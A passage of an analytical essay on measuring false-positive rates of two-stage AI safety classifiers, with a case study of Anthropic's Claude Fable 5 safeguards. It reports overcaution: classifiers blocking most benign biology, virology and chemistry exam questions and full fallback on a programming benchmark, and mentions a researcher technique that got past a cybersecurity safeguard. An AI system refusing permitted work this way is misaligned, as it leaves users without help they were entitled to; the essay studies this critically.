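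Suppose a detector that takes little compute produces normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for benign items and 3 for attacks. If it works alone and can flag only 0.1% of benign items, it needs a threshold of 3.09 and catches 46% of attacks. If it can pass 10% of benign items to a second stage, the threshold falls to 1.28 and 96% of attacks reach that stage.

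The looser threshold is also much easier to set. Estimating a 10% rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 640 benign items, compared with 64,000 for a 0.1% rate. The shape of the far tail hardly matters either. But the hard statistical problem moves to the second stage, which still has to keep refusals very rare.

A probe makes a very good first stage because it uses almost no extra compute. When both stages were exchange classifiers, the first accounted for about 77% of the total compute because it processed all traffic. Replacing it with a probe would cut the relative compute from 27.8 to about 6.4, and sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10% would cut it further to 3.5, the figure in the table.

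### Why the error rates don't multiply

It is tempting to multiply the two stages' FPRs to get the FPR of the whole system. The correct formula is

FPR of the system = FPR of stage 1 × P(stage 2 fires, given a benign item that stage 1 flagged).

The last term is usually much higher than the second stage's ordinary FPR, because harmless inputs such as questions about toxins tend to score high on both detectors. For two exchange classifiers, multiplying 10% by 0.1% gives a predicted refusal rate of 0.01%. The measured rate was 0.036%, even though the second classifier's own rate on production traffic may have been below 0.1%.

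An operator who doesn't know how the two stages' errors overlap can only say that the system's FPR is no higher than the lower of the two stages' FPRs. Likewise, if the first stage forwards 95% of attacks and the second would catch 90% by itself, the system catches between 85% and 90%.

In the production system the two decisions can't be independent, because the final score weights the probe's logit at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's rankings of jailbreak attempts were less similar than those of two text classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe and classifier caught more attacks. That measurement used only attacks, so it doesn't show how much their false alarms overlap. The probe alone flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did, despite having the same overall refusal rate on WildChat.

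An operator can avoid the problem by calibrating the two stages as one detector. With the first threshold already fixed, the operator gives the lowest possible score to every benign item that the first stage clears and keeps the second-stage score for every other item. The conformal rule then applies to these combined scores, regardless of how the two stages' errors are related.

A first stage can also look for a topic instead of misuse. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first tier only checks whether content is related to biology, and sends related content to a classifier that uses more compute. A harmless biology question that reaches the second tier isn't a false positive for the first, so the first tier's flag rate mostly measures how much biology content the service handles.

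### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that the new safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model). In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests.

The figure is about a hundred times the 0.05% for weapons classifiers, but the two aren't directly comparable because the first counts sessions and the second counts queries. Suppose that every session has 100 requests and 5% of sessions contain at least one flag. The rate per request is then 0.05% if each of those sessions has exactly one flag, and 5% if every request in them is flagged. Anthropic's figure is compatible with either. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that its apps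 stay on the Opus model after a switch unless the user changes back, so sessions probably have few flags each. The checks cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a long session can trigger a flag even if the user types nothing unusual.

The classifiers' scope matters at least as much as the unit. Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Some of the flagged sessions were therefore harmless ones that the classifiers were supposed to flag.

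Anthropic has since revised the safeguards several times:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | New cybersecurity classifier | More flags on benign coding and debugging, no rate given |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing |
| 1 September | More precise cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1, which also allow searches for vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |

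Blocking a single attack can raise the false-positive rate, as happened with the June change. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also caused more false alarms in routine programming.

Anthropic's announcements give the two later changes as relative reductions, without the starting rates, so an 85% reduction could mean a fall from 100% to 15% or from 1% to 0.15%. Part of the 60% reduction comes from permitting something that the safeguards used to block, rather than from better detection. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% both as fewer false positives and as fewer interventions, which also include correct ones. In August, the 85% referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but the September announcement applied it to benign requests about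 elementary biology and medicine.

The meaning of "false positive" also varies. In June, Anthropic used the term for benign requests that it deliberately blocked as a safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Under that definition, a developer could lower its false-positive rate by prohibiting more uses, while still blocking all the same harmless requests. The card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but also a wider safety margin and safeguards that are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

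Anthropic's help page, which now also covers Fable 5.2, still tells users to expect high fallback rates in routine cybersecurity work and doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology. It lists biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output in those three categories but not in others.

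### Who gets the false alarms

A safety detector can have an average false-positive rate below 5% and still make the model almost unusable for some groups of users. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from soon after Fable 5's launch, gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The questions came from MMLU, a standard set of academic exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects.

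| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so Anthropic's models do not refuse them in general. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes.

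The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects were tested. In the four affected subjects, the classifiers blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. If those subjects made up 2% of a service's benign requests and no other benign requests raised an alarm, the overall FPR would be only 1.4%, but a biology student could still have most of their questions blocked.

The test is small, but it shows a serious problem in biology. The classifiers blocked 15 out of 15 questions, which implies, even allowing for chance, that they would block at least 78% of similar ones. The headline claim that school biology fared worse than virology is weaker, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The computer security result shows only that the classifiers allowed factual exam questions, not that they handled security work well. The test also preceded the August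 update.

The effects of another safeguard were expected to be even more concentrated. At launch, Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, without telling the affected users. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about software and AI, quoted the original estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share lower but still far above 0.03%.

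Anthropic soon made these interventions visible. In a statement that Willison also quoted, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. A spokesperson warned in Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. Hidden interventions make false alarms harder to find, though, because users can't report something they don't know has happened.

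Complaints can show which harmless requests a detector flags, but not how often it flags them. A hundred complaints from biologists could follow a hundred biology requests or a million. People who get an ordinary answer have no reason to report it, and some users are much more likely to complain than others.

Benchmarks have a known number of tasks, so a rate can be calculated, but those tasks are not typical traffic. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. This is a serious problem for anyone doing similar work, but the rate can't be compared with the under-5% figure for sessions.

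### What developers disclose about thresholds

Anthropic has disclosed that it sets thresholds for its weapons classifiers by counting refusals on a public data set and choosing the threshold that gives the intended rate. Its announcements about Fable 5 describe a safety margin and illustrate it with diagrams, but give no target false-positive rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the original model describes the same design for cybersecurity misuse, a probe followed by a classifier, but gives no threshold in that description. Anthropic put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner.

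The same card reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. The announcements give no comparable figure for ordinary coding sessions, such as the share of harmless sessions flagged. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell how many false alarms the operator accepted to reach that detection rate.

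Other developers have disclosed different rules for setting thresholds. Google's researchers minimised a weighted mix of errors for their Gemini probes. Cisco sets each release's score scale by its false-positive rate on benign data. Cunningham and colleagues outline OpenAI's two-tier filter but give no threshold or error rate.

Anthropic describes methods for its weapons classifiers that use neither a fitted tail nor a high-probability bound. That is reasonable for an overall budget of 0.1%, because counting works well with as much traffic as the company has. It is less reasonable for small groups of users or for much stricter budgets. The 2025 paper puts 95% error bars on its measured refusal rates, but these describe the uncertainty in one test and don't guarantee anything about later traffic.

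The published figures probably leave a bigger gap on drift than on sampling error. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 compare different versions of the safeguards, so they don't show how any one version performed as traffic changed. For the weapons detector in production, the only figure is a one-month average. A steady rate of 0.05% would produce that average, but so would 0.03% on 30 days and 0.65% on the other. Daily flag rates at a fixed threshold, together with reviews of a sample of the alarms, would distinguish these cases, but no such series seems to be public for any of these detectors.
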